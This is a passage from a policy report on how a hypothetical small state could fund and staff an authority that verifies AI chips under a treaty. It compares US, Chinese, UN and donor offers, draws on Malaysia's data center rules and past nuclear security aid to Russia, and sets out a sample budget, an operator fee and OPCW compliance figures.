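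Deals between governments involve much larger sums. In November the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) valued the chips that Qatar may now import at tens of billions of dollars. An agreement with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 led to the campus near Abu Dhabi. Although the UAE is a close partner, advanced chips for it now require a license unless only preapproved entities take part in the transaction, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

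This requirement comes from the November rule on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, which took effect on the 19th. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, sets the rule's limit in a unit called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,000 by 16 gives 16,000. The limit of 12 million is therefore equivalent to about 750 chips. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The operator of Lomara's original hall would be over the limit if it rented 4% of its 20,000 chips, or 800, to companies with Chinese parents.

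The conditions also apply after delivery. If an installed chip starts serving such customers above the limit, the operator needs American authorization. Exporters should keep records of how the data center checks its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Lomara's authority would want almost the same records, but under the rule they go to the exporter.

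BIS (2026) defends the rule as closing a loophole that let Chinese companies rent, in third countries, the best American chips, which they couldn't buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how these rentals made Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand leading importers of the chips. The same article mocks BIS for claiming that such rentals had been illegal since 2023, although many companies had thought them lawful. Morrison Foerster also calls the agency's statements about past rentals contestable. Host states have reason for caution, because an operator could follow the published rules for years and then learn that the supplier's government had read them differently.

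*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the US administration should use the export programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If the programme does approve such deals, a buyer like Lomara may get little from the official label that it couldn't have negotiated with the companies directly.

### The Chinese plans and courses

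China presented its offer at the United Nations in September 2024, in the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. It promised to help developing countries build AI infrastructure, use AI in their industries, train people, and cooperate on data and safety. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China would hold ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a second document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, at a conference in Shanghai. It added joint laboratories and platforms through which countries could recognize one another's safety tests. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Lomara should ask to see the organization's budget, staff list and course programme before treating it as a source of help.

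Some of the courses did take place. Officials from several dozen countries attended a workshop in Shanghai in September 2024, and a second one followed in Beijing in May 2025. A workshop for a mixed group of officials can introduce the subject, but Lomara's engineer needs 20 working days with real job logs.

Much of what China supplies comes from its companies. Huawei and others have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also let anyone download their models. These models may be the most useful part of the offer for a poor government, since nobody abroad can switch off a copy that runs on the government's own server.

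Li argued that without the Chinese approach, AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. This argument appeals to governments that American export controls have shut out or might shut out. Critics answer that China's 2017 intelligence law requires its companies to help the state's intelligence services, and that Chinese models avoid subjects the government censors.

Secrecy is a more direct problem for verification. *How China Lends* (Gelpern et al., 2021) examined 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 countries and found that every one signed since 2014 had a confidentiality clause. The loans were for many purposes, so a data center deal might differ. But if Lomara signed a similar clause, it might have to break its contract to show treaty inspectors who owns the chips.

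### The UN, Europe and the World Bank

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024 without a vote. The United States led the March resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI for development, and China led the July resolution, on capacity-building. Each country co-sponsored the other's text. The resolutions encourage states to share technology and training but do not require anyone to pay for it. A UN working group led by China and Zambia has since promoted capacity-building. In November 2026, Zambia complained that travel money for the next Dialogue was missing, which suggests how far funding lags behind these efforts.

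In 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed a voluntary fund of $1 billion to $3 billion for AI capacity. That is small relative to the cost of hardware. At $30,000 a chip, the 67,000 accelerators in Lomara's enlarged site would cost about $2 billion, so even $3 billion could equip only one such site, or perhaps two with cheaper chips. Training costs much less. One percent of $3 billion would pay for the inspection team shared by eight states for more than 15 years, at the $1.9 million a year assumed earlier.

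UNESCO, the UN's education and culture organization, already works with governments on AI rules. Its readiness assessment is a long questionnaire for officials about their country's laws, institutions and skills. The assessment could show that Lomara has no AI regulator, but it doesn't test whether anyone there can find a chip in a server rack.

The European Union's strength is lending officials. Under its TAIEX scheme, civil servants from member states visit foreign ministries for a few days to explain a law or procedure, and under Twinning they work with one institution for a year or more. Both schemes aim mainly to bring a partner's rules closer to the EU's own, which helps a country that wants to join or trade with the EU. A small state elsewhere might end up with a law too complicated for it to enforce.

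Britain announced an £80 million programme called AI for Development in November 2023, with Canada and other partners. Its aims include AI laboratories at African universities and help for at least ten countries in writing rules on AI. The World Bank lends governments money for networks, data centers and digital services. It publishes many of its project documents, so Lomara's parliament could read the terms. However, the money must be repaid, and a project can take years to prepare.

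| Provider | Hardware | Cloud access | User training | Regulatory skills | Verification skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American export packages | Yes | Yes | Not a required layer | No | No |
| American deals and chip licenses | Yes | Through private companies | No | No | No |
| China's two plans | Promised | Promised | Yes, short courses | Some, on safety | No |
| United Nations | Proposed fund | Proposed fund | Some | Yes, through UNESCO | No |
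| European Union | Some infrastructure | Little | Some | Yes | No |
| Britain's AI for Development | Little | Little | Yes, through universities | Yes | No |
| World Bank | Loans | Loans | Loans | Loans and advice | No |

The last column records what the providers advertise. A lecturer in Shanghai or an official on a TAIEX visit may well have talked about counting chips, but none of the providers advertises a course for training inspectors.

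The closest existing help is export control training. For years the US State Department and the EU have taught foreign customs and licensing officers to stop trade in goods that could go into weapons. Lomara's customs officers could use this training to trace shipments and spot false papers. It would not be enough, because an export control officer looks for shipments to forbidden buyers, while a treaty authority has to account for every accelerator and find out what it computed.

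### Malaysia between the two powers

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It has approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 are operating. American cloud companies are among the biggest customers, and Chinese companies have also been important ones. Malaysian mobile networks use Chinese equipment.

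Accepting offers from both the United States and China makes sense for a country like Malaysia, since it can use competition between suppliers to get better prices and avoid depending on one government. Similarly, Huawei built Kenya's national data center at Konza with Chinese financing, and five years later Kenya welcomed a plan by Microsoft and G42 to build another. A government that has just seen one power suddenly change its rules has good reason to maintain ties with the other.

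Each power can object when a state accepts the other's offer. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy Huawei's AI chips on a national scale, alongside DeepSeek's models. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day. Earlier that month the US Bureau of Industry and Security had warned companies worldwide that using certain Huawei AI chips could break American export law. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips.

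Malaysia came under more pressure in November 2026, after the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a local company, ran Nvidia chips at a Johor data center on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba (recounted in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). On 12 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said he could see no law under which to investigate Speedmatrix if it had bought the chips for its own use (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Speedmatrix's parent company, Megaspeed, said it took its duties under American law extremely seriously. Within two weeks, Malaysian agencies were looking into Speedmatrix, and Johari was referring questions about a police investigation to the Home Minister.

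The minister has now promised a law that will make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import. This would provide much of the register that a treaty needs. But according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), operators will have to declare only chips that fall under American export controls, so a data center full of other chips might not have to declare any. Malaysia designed the register to satisfy Washington, but a treaty that included China would need a register that also covered Chinese chips.

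Critics also doubt that the disclosures will be reliable. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points to the lack of physical audits and to how much the power use of real chips varies. Malaysia could meet the first objection by giving its inspectors the right to open the racks. The second applies to any authority that relies on electricity meters.

Malaysia is in a weak position because the US government may get a list of its data centers' Chinese customers before Malaysia has one. Operators who already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get an American license, while the Malaysian government expects to put its own data center bill before parliament in 2027. In late November its trade ministry didn't yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US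 chip curb, Minister says* (2026). An analyst quoted there found this understandable because most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients and had never had to disclose who those clients were.

### Comparing the terms

Malaysia's experience suggests that before accepting an offer, a host state should compare the conditions, access to the underlying material, the freedom to use a rival's tools, and what remains when the supplier leaves.

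**Conditions.** American conditions are public and detailed, but Washington can change them without asking the host. The November rule runs to 132 pages and took effect three days after BIS released it, before public comments were due. Commerce could also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chinese conditions may be lighter on paper but harder to find out if the contract is secret. Lomara should insist on one document that lists every condition, and on the right to show it to parliament and treaty inspectors. If the supplier will not let inspectors see the document, Lomara should turn down the offer, because the secret terms could put it in breach of the treaty.

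**Access to source material.** An authority needs the serial numbers, customer records and job logs, and the manuals and code for any software it uses. Under the American rule, the exporter ends up with much of the customer information. Lomara can require, as a condition of the site's license, that its authority also get a copy. Downloadable Chinese models are more open than most American packages because Lomara can keep and test them, but they don't show who rents the chips. If a donor provides software for the chip register, Lomara should get the source code and be able to export all the data in a common format. Otherwise the donor could see Lomara's list of chips or cut off access to it.

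**Freedom to use a rival's tools.** Using two suppliers is meant as insurance, but it protects a state less if one supplier might leave because of the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American supplier has a 10% chance of pulling out within five years if Lomara uses only American equipment. If Lomara adds Chinese equipment, that chance rises to 30%, while the Chinese supplier has a 10% chance of leaving for its own reasons. The chance of losing both suppliers is then 3%, compared with a 10% chance of losing everything under the American-only plan, but the chance of losing the American equipment triples. This might still be worthwhile for a government that fears a total cutoff more than a partial one.

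The authority itself shouldn't have to choose, because its inspectors must be able to check whatever equipment a company brings into the country. Inspectors trained only on Nvidia's software could not check a hall that used Huawei chips. Lomara should ask for exercises on job logs from both kinds of system, and reject any training agreement that forbids it to accept a rival's course.

American rules also tend to push a host toward American operators. US-headquartered companies can receive chips in Malaysia without a license but must file monthly reports, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect these companies to gain ground as a result. An authority trained by American export officials might therefore look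 hardest at Chinese customers and least at American ones, although a treaty would cover both.

**Exit.** Cloud access can end within a day, leaving the user with only the data it has copied. Chips that Lomara or a local company owns will keep running, at least until they need spare parts or software updates. Training remains useful only while the people who took it remember it and stay in their jobs. Before signing, Lomara should ask for a year's notice of any withdrawal, a full copy of its records and a license to keep using the software. A supplier's government could still forbid it to honor these terms, so Lomara should keep its own copy of everything from the first day.

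The authority can test whether the copy is good enough by running an exit drill once a year. For one week it would work without the supplier's software, cloud or staff, and prepare a complete declaration of the site from its own files. If it couldn't, it would discover the dependence while the supplier was still there to help fix it.

Lomara's bargaining power is greatest before it signs for hardware, because afterwards the supplier has little reason to add anything. The American route for single deals might give it room to negotiate, since those packages need to include only what the deal requires. Lomara could ask for a list of every chip's serial number, job logs that its own officials can read, and a 20-day placement at a computing center that doesn't belong to the owner of its site, since that owner would have a conflict of interest. Lomara should make the same request, in the same words,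 to a Chinese supplier.

Neither the United States nor China should write the tests for Lomara's inspectors, because American officials might doubt the findings of inspectors trained by China, and Chinese officials might equally doubt those of inspectors trained by the United States. A UN body or a group of states that both powers accept could write the exercises and mark the tests, while American, Chinese and other engineers did the teaching. The two governments might agree to this, since they supported each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024, but helping foreign inspectors find hidden chips would be a larger commitment than voting for a resolution on cooperation.

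## Paying for the authority without lasting dependence on donors

The donor that trains Lomara's inspectors may one day stop helping, but Lomara would still owe the other treaty members an accurate declaration. If it could not produce one without outside money, experts or tools, it would be dependent on donors.

### Money, experts and tools

A government can test for each kind of dependence with a plain question.

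| Dependence | Question | How to check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Who pays the salaries? | Read the payroll and the bank statements | A grant pays the official who signs the declaration |
| Experts | Who can read the data? | Give local staff a month of job logs while the visiting engineer is away | Nobody can tell whether the logs make sense |
| Tools | Who can repair the equipment? | Look at service contracts, spare parts and passwords | Only the supplier can open the database |

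An authority can pass one of these tests and fail another. If Lomara paid all its staff from taxes but kept its chip register in software that only the donor could repair, one broken server could prevent it from making its next declaration.

For money, Lomara can also work out how long it would last on its own:

months left = reserve ÷ monthly payment from donors

Suppose the authority costs $1 million a year, donors pay $700,000 of it and there is $175,000 in the bank. Donors then pay about $58,000 a month, so if they stopped, the authority would have three months to find another source. The effect of losing donated experts and tools is harder to calculate. A borrowed engineer's departure does no damage until the next batch of usage records arrives, and a scanner works until a part fails. But money can't fix those problems quickly, since a new engineer needs a month of training abroad before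 starting work.

### Four sources of money

Assessed contributions are the shares of a treaty organization's budget that its members must pay. They are the steadiest outside money, but they pay for the inspectorate and its courses, and seldom for an official's salary in a member's capital. They also arrive late, though members are supposed to pay within 30 days of being billed. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), late payments in 2025 forced the organization to take €3.0 million from its working capital, the cash it keeps for such gaps, and it narrowly avoided taking more in November.

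Voluntary contributions are gifts beyond the assessed share, and the giver usually chooses the purpose. By March 2026, donors had put €8.2 million into an OPCW fund for Ukraine. Of that, €4.8 million was unspent, more than the organization had to draw from its reserve the year before, but money for Ukraine's protection presumably can't be used to pay inspectors elsewhere. The *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) calls voluntary contributions a valuable supplement. They are much more than a supplement for Syria, whose new government says it has neither the resources nor the expertise to eliminate what remains of the old regime's chemical weapons. The OPCW expects to need extra money, goods and staff from its members for any further work there.

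The state's own budget gives Lomara the most control, but a finance minister can cut a small office that few voters have heard of. The fourth source is a fee on data center operators. Fees suit AI better than chemicals, because most of the chemical treaty's poorer members have no large chemical plant to charge. The Programme for Africa is funded by assessed and voluntary contributions, so it has no experience with fees.

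### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump froze American foreign aid for 90 days. Four days later the State Department told virtually all the programmes that relied on that aid to stop work, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. puts virtually all foreign aid on 90-day hold, issues 'stop-work' order* (2025).

The order also suspended two programmes that trained IAEA inspectors and supplied the agency with equipment and laboratory tools, according to Turko (2025), who cites New York Times reporting. One had resumed by early March. SEJ's *Atomic Detectives Who Inspect Iran Sites Are Affected by Trump Aid Freeze*, a summary of the same reporting, adds that some experts feared the disruption would drive talented people out of the field. If they were right, a pause in funding can do harm that continues after the money returns.

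Other cuts followed. In March 2025 Congress took $185 million from the nonproliferation budget of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that runs much of this assistance, and gave it to weapons work (Liang 2025, *Congress Cuts NNSA Nonproliferation Budget*). In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international organizations, including the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which had helped keep Soviet weapons scientists from working for rogue states (Euromaidan Press 2026, *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*).

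Much American assistance survived, though. Congress kept the State Department account for nonproliferation, counterterrorism and demining at $870 million for 2026, the same as the year before, according to USGLC, a coalition that lobbies for the foreign affairs budget. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, an American budget document, sets aside $95 million from that account for the IAEA. In May 2026 the State Department still listed a chemical security grant programme, the Bureau of International Security-Nonproliferation's *Countering Chemical Weapons Threats*. The programme's stated purposes include keeping chemical weapons materials from US adversaries and enforcing US sanctions, which may not be priorities for a recipient.

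For recipients, the main problem was that nobody could tell in advance which programme would stop. An authority in Lomara's position would have needed about $173,000 in reserve to get through a 90-day freeze. Keeping that small sum in the bank seems a better precaution than trying to predict which donor will be reliable.

### American help with Russia's nuclear material

The longest attempt to hand over this kind of work took place in Russia, a far stronger state than Lomara.

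The Soviet Union protected its nuclear material largely by closing off the cities that held it and controlling who could enter or leave. That system broke down after 1991, when the government ran short of money and nuclear workers lost their privileges. American officials feared that someone would steal plutonium from Russia, which held at least 120,000 kg by a 2013 estimate. A bomb can be made with 8 kg.

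The United States spent more than $1 billion over two decades helping Russia secure its nuclear material, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. By 2010 the work focused on 25 sites. American specialists and Russian staff installed fences and cameras, sealed containers, controlled access with badges, and set up measuring equipment and databases to track the material. Other projects helped Russian agencies write regulations and train inspectors.

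The plan was for Russia to take over the upkeep. The NNSA listed seven things a site needed in order to keep its system working:

- an office with clear responsibility for it
- written procedures
- training on site
- knowledge of what the system costs to run
- maintenance, with spare parts
- tests of whether the system works
- a record of every change to it

American teams rated each site on each point from low to high. Between the ratings that GAO examined in 2010 and the last ones, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high scores rose by about half and the number of low scores fell by about half, though many sites still had low scores.

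GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) already described the long-term upkeep as uncertain. American law required Russia to take sole responsibility for it by 1 January 2013. In 2010 GAO judged that the NNSA would probably miss that deadline, and Congress extended it to 1 January 2018.

Cooperation didn't last that long. Joint work with Russia's defence ministry stopped in 2013, when the main legal agreement expired. By then the two sides had finished substantial upgrades at warhead sites, but much of the planned work on training, testing and maintenance never took place, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. In early 2014 Russia annexed Crimea, and the US Energy Department slowed several joint projects, the Pulitzer Center reported. In December Russian officials told the Americans they were ending cooperation by Rosatom, the state nuclear company, and American access to its sites. Upgrades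 at eight of those sites were left unfinished, according to the Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015). Also in December, Congress withheld the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for the work in 2015.

One unfinished project was a $300,000 software update for a site's central alarm station. The NNSA had set the money aside, but Russia ended cooperation before signing. Some of the cameras from the early years were already obsolete.

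Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard, told The World (2015) that Russia's leaders could no longer say, for political reasons, that "Russia is a weak country that needs US help to manage its material". A recipient's voters and generals may find help humiliating even if the donor does not, particularly once the two countries have quarrelled.

### What happened after 2014

American staff had lost access to the sites and the Russian government refused to let GAO interview officials, so GAO could establish little about the sites' condition when it investigated in 2018 and 2019. Some of the American officials, laboratory staff and outside experts it consulted thought Russia was spending enough, while others doubted that it had replaced the lost American funds. A few worried that site managers would cut security first in a recession, because it earns nothing. The outside experts were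 most concerned about theft by employees, and thought the sites were probably not protecting themselves adequately against it.

Dmitry Kovchegin, writing for the Stimson Center, is more optimistic. From published regulations, purchasing records and the sites' websites, he concluded that Russia can pay for nuclear security and was still improving it. He estimated the spending at no less than hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also found that some nuclear material had never been measured, staff didn't take threats seriously, and corruption was common. In 2017 investigators found that a site manager had accepted and paid for a badly built perimeter.

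These accounts are compatible, because purchasing records can show that a site bought a fence or a detector but reveal little about whether a guard would report a colleague. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2023), a non-profit that scores countries' nuclear security, gave Russia 64 out of 100 for preventing insider threats and 50 for security culture, both unchanged since 2020.

Some of what the Americans paid for lasted. *Russian Nuclear Security Update #16*, a newsletter (vaee, 2024), reports that a training center they had helped set up with money and expertise hosted a conference in St. Petersburg for 500 cybersecurity staff in June 2024. Dependence on foreign equipment lasted too. Western companies had made many of the mass spectrometers that Russian sites use to measure nuclear material, and the cooperation programme had supplied a good number of them. One of the makers, Thermo Fisher,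 stopped selling in Russia in March 2022. *Russian Nuclear Security Update #18* (vaee, 2024) reports that two years later a fuel plant near Moscow was ready to accept substitute parts to repair two of the company's instruments. It is unclear from the newsletter whether those two came from the American programme.

Russia coped with the loss of donor money because its economy had recovered and it had a large nuclear industry of its own. Lomara has neither advantage. If donors stopped funding Lomara's authority as suddenly, it would probably lose its staff, even if it kept the fence and the scanners.

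The Americans also lost most of their insight into the sites, because it had come through the assistance itself. An AI treaty should keep inspection separate from assistance by giving foreign inspectors a right of entry, so that they can still count Lomara's chips in a year when no donor gives anything.

Lomara should also learn to repair its first scanner before it accepts a second. At the defence ministry's sites, equipment came first, and much of the upkeep was still to be done when the agreement ran out.

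### Does help last elsewhere?

Other evidence is thin and comes mostly from the donor's auditors. The NNSA's Megaports Initiative gave foreign seaports equipment to detect radioactive cargo, trained local staff and helped countries maintain the equipment. It had spent about $850 million by the end of 2011 and finished 42 of 100 planned projects by August 2012, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012). GAO also noted that the US administration then proposed cutting the initiative's budget by about 85%. Countries that had counted on several more years of American maintenance would have had to find the money themselves.

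In a separate review, GAO found that the NNSA was asking partner countries to pay more of the costs but kept no systematic record of what they paid. Without that record, a donor can't tell whether a state is gradually taking over the costs. Lomara and its donors should publish one page a year listing who paid for what.

None of these reviews followed a group of countries for ten years after the help ended, or compared them with similar countries that received none. GAO came closest, in Russia, but could not gain access. Algeria's laboratory won its OPCW status after ten years of assistance and lost it within another two years. This is only one case, but it suggests that skills can slip even when no donor withdraws.

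### When the donor's companies run the site

American companies operate nearly half of the large data center projects outside the United States, by the investment-weighted count cited earlier. If Lomara's operator were American and the US government paid most of the authority's costs, the authority would be checking a company from its main donor's country.

Suppose the inspectors found 670 accelerators missing, worth about $20 million. The company would complain to its own government, which might ask why it was paying $700,000 a year for the authority. Lomara's officials know who pays them, and even without an order they might decide that the missing chips were probably a clerical error. A donor that competes with the company's home country might instead press for accusations that the evidence doesn't support.

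No AI treaty has rules on this yet, so the following safeguards are proposals. Donors should pay into a common fund that the international inspectorate manages, and should not be able to reserve their money for a particular site or forbid its use at one. An expert on loan from a government should not inspect a site that companies from the same country own, operate or rent. This rule would keep some of the best-qualified engineers from inspecting sites with American companies, because the engineers who know American equipment best are often American. They could still teach Lomara's staff at a computing center elsewhere.

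The inspectorate should also repeat some of the random chip checks itself. Officials who know that a check may be repeated have a reason to resist the donor, and they can give the donor that reason.

Charging the operator a fee creates a similar conflict of interest, since the company would be funding its own inspectors. The conflict is milder if parliament sets the fee and the company cannot negotiate or withhold it.

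### A budget for an authority of twelve

Lomara's cheapest option is to share inspectors with its neighbors. The budget below covers the more expensive case, in which it finds no partner. It adds a second data center engineer, a third inspector and a finance officer who collects the fee to the nine people proposed earlier. These twelve people fill 10.25 full-time posts.

The costs are assumptions that use the same pay as the earlier comparison of shared and separate teams. Lomara would have to replace them with figures from its own pay scale and suppliers' quotations.

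| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two data center engineers | $200,000 | $100,000 each, double the ordinary rate |
| 8.25 other posts | $412,500 | $50,000 each |
| Training and yearly test | $60,000 | Placements abroad, courses for newcomers |
| Equipment | $50,000 | $250,000 of scanners, meters and offline computers, replaced every five years |
| Office, vehicles and travel | $100,000 | |
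| Outside technicians | $60,000 | Opening servers, testing security |
| Unforeseen costs | $117,500 | |
| **Total** | **$1,000,000** | |

Salaries make up about 61% of the budget, so payroll is the first place to look for dependence on donor money. Doubling all salaries would raise the budget to about $1.6 million.

The company would spend about 3,000 times as much on the site as the authority spends in a year. By the earlier estimate, the accelerators alone would cost about $2 billion. The building, power supply and cooling would add $1 billion if they cost $10 million per megawatt, which is another assumption. Even if the authority's budget turns out to be three times the estimate, the company can afford to pay most of it.

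### The fee

Lomara could charge each site a fixed amount plus an amount for its size:

yearly fee = $400,000 + $3,000 × megawatts of grid connection

The 100 MW site would pay $700,000, and the original hall of about 28 MW would pay $484,000. The fixed part of the fee is large because a small site takes almost as long to inspect as a big one. The larger site's fee is about $10 per chip. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and is busy half the time, it earns $8,760 a year, so the fee is roughly a tenth of one percent of that income. I doubt any company would move a data center to avoid it.

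Sites would normally pay a fee based on the size of their grid connection, which the energy ministry already knows. Sites that generate their own power would pay according to the capacity of their generators. A fee per chip would be simpler to explain, but it would reward companies for declaring fewer chips.

The company should pay a year in advance, into an account that only the authority can use. One expert told GAO that Russian nuclear sites with income of their own, for example from selling medical isotopes, could pay for security more easily. But that income helps only if it is reserved for security, and a finance ministry is as likely as a site manager to spend it on something that seems more urgent. Fines should go to the general treasury, so that inspectors gain nothing from finding a violation.

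The company should also pay a deposit equal to one year's fee when it gets its license. If it closes the site, the fees stop, but the authority still has to find out where 67,000 chips have gone. The company would get its deposit back once it had accounted for all of them.

### Handing over the costs

Donors would still have to cover the first year or two, before the law is in force and the enlarged site is running. They would also buy the first set of equipment for $250,000. Lomara's treasury would pay $300,000 a year from the start, which covers six posts, including the head, the declarations officer and two inspectors. The people who sign and check the declaration would therefore never depend on a donor for their wages.

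| Year | Donors | Operator's fee | State budget | Who reads the usage records | Who looks after the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700,000 | 0 | $300,000 | A visiting engineer, with Lomara's two beside them | The supplier, with local staff watching |
| 2 | $350,000 | $350,000 | $300,000 | Lomara's engineers; the visitor checks their work | Local staff do routine repairs |
| 3 | 0 | $700,000 | $300,000 | Lomara's engineers; the visitor comes for one month | The authority buys its own spare parts |
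| 4 | 0 | $700,000 | $300,000 | Lomara's engineers alone | The authority, including a week without the supplier |

Donors would spend $1.3 million, including the equipment but not the one-month loan of an engineer in the third year. The fee starts halfway through the second year. If parliament has not acted by then, Lomara could try to collect the fee as a condition of the site's license, provided its licensing law allows that.

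Donors can transfer money faster than skills, so a visiting engineer should stay until local engineers can find a training run that somebody has hidden in the logs, even if that takes until the fifth year. Lomara should ask both donors and suppliers for a year's notice before they end their support, but it would be unwise to rely on that promise, because the work in Russia ended abruptly.

A fee cannot fund the authority where there is no company to charge. In Kazakhstan, where the state owns the supercomputer, a fee would only move public money from one office to another. A poor state with one publicly owned site would have to fund the authority from its own budget or rely on permanent outside money.

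### Dependence that does no harm

Some dependence is sensible. Most OPCW members have no designated laboratory and rely on other countries' chemists, and Montserrat kept its aviation safety rating because Britain oversees it. Hardly any state could make its own accelerators or the instruments that test them. If Lomara trained specialists for every task, it would pay them to sit idle for most of the year, and then they would leave.

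One could also argue that other countries should go on paying, since they gain at least as much as Lomara does from knowing what its data center computes. A minister in Lomara might reasonably ask why a country of four million should pay to reassure Washington and Beijing. If 50 poor host states each needed $300,000 a year, the total would be $15 million, which a treaty's members could cover through their assessed contributions.

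I find this persuasive for money, provided the payments are obligatory and no single government can stop them. Late payments would still cause trouble, as they did at the OPCW, so the states would need reserves. A state that pays nothing may also care less about the work, so there is reason for Lomara to pay at least the head of the authority and the declarations officer.

Relying on outside experts is acceptable when several countries could supply them and the treaty members have agreed in advance on who sends whom. It becomes dangerous if the only available expert works for a government with a stake in the result. Similarly, a foreign-made scanner is harmless if another factory makes an equivalent, but a register that only one supplier can open gives that supplier control over the declaration.

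Lomara can't hand over its responsibility for the declaration, so someone on its own payroll has to understand the report well enough to refuse to sign it.

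## Judging whether the help worked

Suppose donors have spent $1.3 million on Lomara's authority, and a member of parliament in a donor country asks what the money achieved. Officials could give the number of courses, which is an activity. They could point to the act that Lomara's parliament passed, which is an output. Or they could describe an effect: Lomara's inspectors found that 200 of the 20,000 accelerators the company had declared were missing, and a court fined the company.

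Activities are the easiest to count. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW ran 36 capacity-building events for its members' experts. A donor can't tell from this figure whether any government now catches false declarations. Effects are much harder to count, partly because a good authority deters companies from making false declarations, and nobody can count the ones that were never made.

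### The worldwide count of laws

The most complete series on national authorities is an output measure, the OPCW's yearly count of members whose laws contain all seven initial measures.

| Members with | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| Some of them | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| None reported | 47 | 29 | 27 |
| Total | 189 | 193 | 193 |

The number of complete sets rose by 23 in 12 years, or about 1.9 a year. In 2025, 63 states still lacked one. At the same pace they would need

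63 ÷ (23 ÷ 12) ≈ 33 years,

which means until about 2058, almost the same date as the African figures gave. This is a way of expressing the pace and not a forecast. The remaining states may be slower than the others because the willing ones have already acted, or a few new governments could pass several stalled drafts in one year.

The count relies on what governments report about their own laws. Each spring the OPCW asks every government to fill in a form, and if one doesn't answer, the OPCW generally leaves its status unchanged. Only 53 states replied in 2014, compared with 136 in 2025. As with the African figures, some of the apparent progress may therefore be old laws that governments reported late.

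Governments without a law are also less likely to answer. In 2025, nine of the 27 such states replied (33%), compared with 77% of the other 166 members. A year earlier, according to the OPCW, 14 of the 29 states then without a reported law answered.

The number of OPCW members reporting rules for collecting the first declarations from their chemical industry fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. Governments seldom repeal such rules, so the earlier figure was probably too high. The OPCW says that some states now report less complete laws than before, and attributes this partly to poor record-keeping in their ministries.

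### Signs closer to enforcement

Even a correct count of laws wouldn't show whether anyone uses them. Declarations, trade figures, and records of prosecutions and inspections come closer to showing that.

**Declarations on time.** Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention with declarable plants or trade must report each year's activities within 90 days of the year's end. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states that declared activities for 2024, of which 69, or 77%, met the deadline. For 2025, 66 states met it.

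States with stronger laws don't always file their declarations on time. Kenya, which had only a draft law, filed on time in both years. Belgium, Denmark and Singapore, which have far more experienced authorities, were late for 2024, though Belgium missed the deadline by only a day. Kuwait sent its 2024 declaration almost a year late. Donors who judged Kenya by its laws alone would therefore underrate the officials who collect its data, but its punctual filing doesn't show whether it could punish a company that lied to those officials.

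The percentage also changes over time, because the OPCW divides by the number of states that have filed so far. At the end of May 2025 the share on time was 69 of 83, or 83%. Seven more states, already late by then, filed afterwards, and the share fell to 77%. States that never file aren't counted. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) gives 68 of 88 on time for 2023, also 77%. It also reports that eight states that had declared activities for 2022 sent nothing for 2023, and the OPCW had to ask them why. If all eight still had something to declare, the share on time was 68 of 96, or 71%.

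According to a footnote in the same report, the OPCW counts a state's whole declaration as on time if any part of it arrives before the deadline. A small office could therefore send its easiest form in March and the difficult ones in July, and the state would still be recorded as on time.

The long-term figures are more encouraging. The number of states that missed the deadline fell from 39 for 2012 to eight for 2018. It jumped to 28 for 2019, whose deadline fell in the first weeks of the pandemic, and has since stayed between 15 and about 20. The fall is hard to attribute to new legislation alone, since reminders and better software may have contributed as much.

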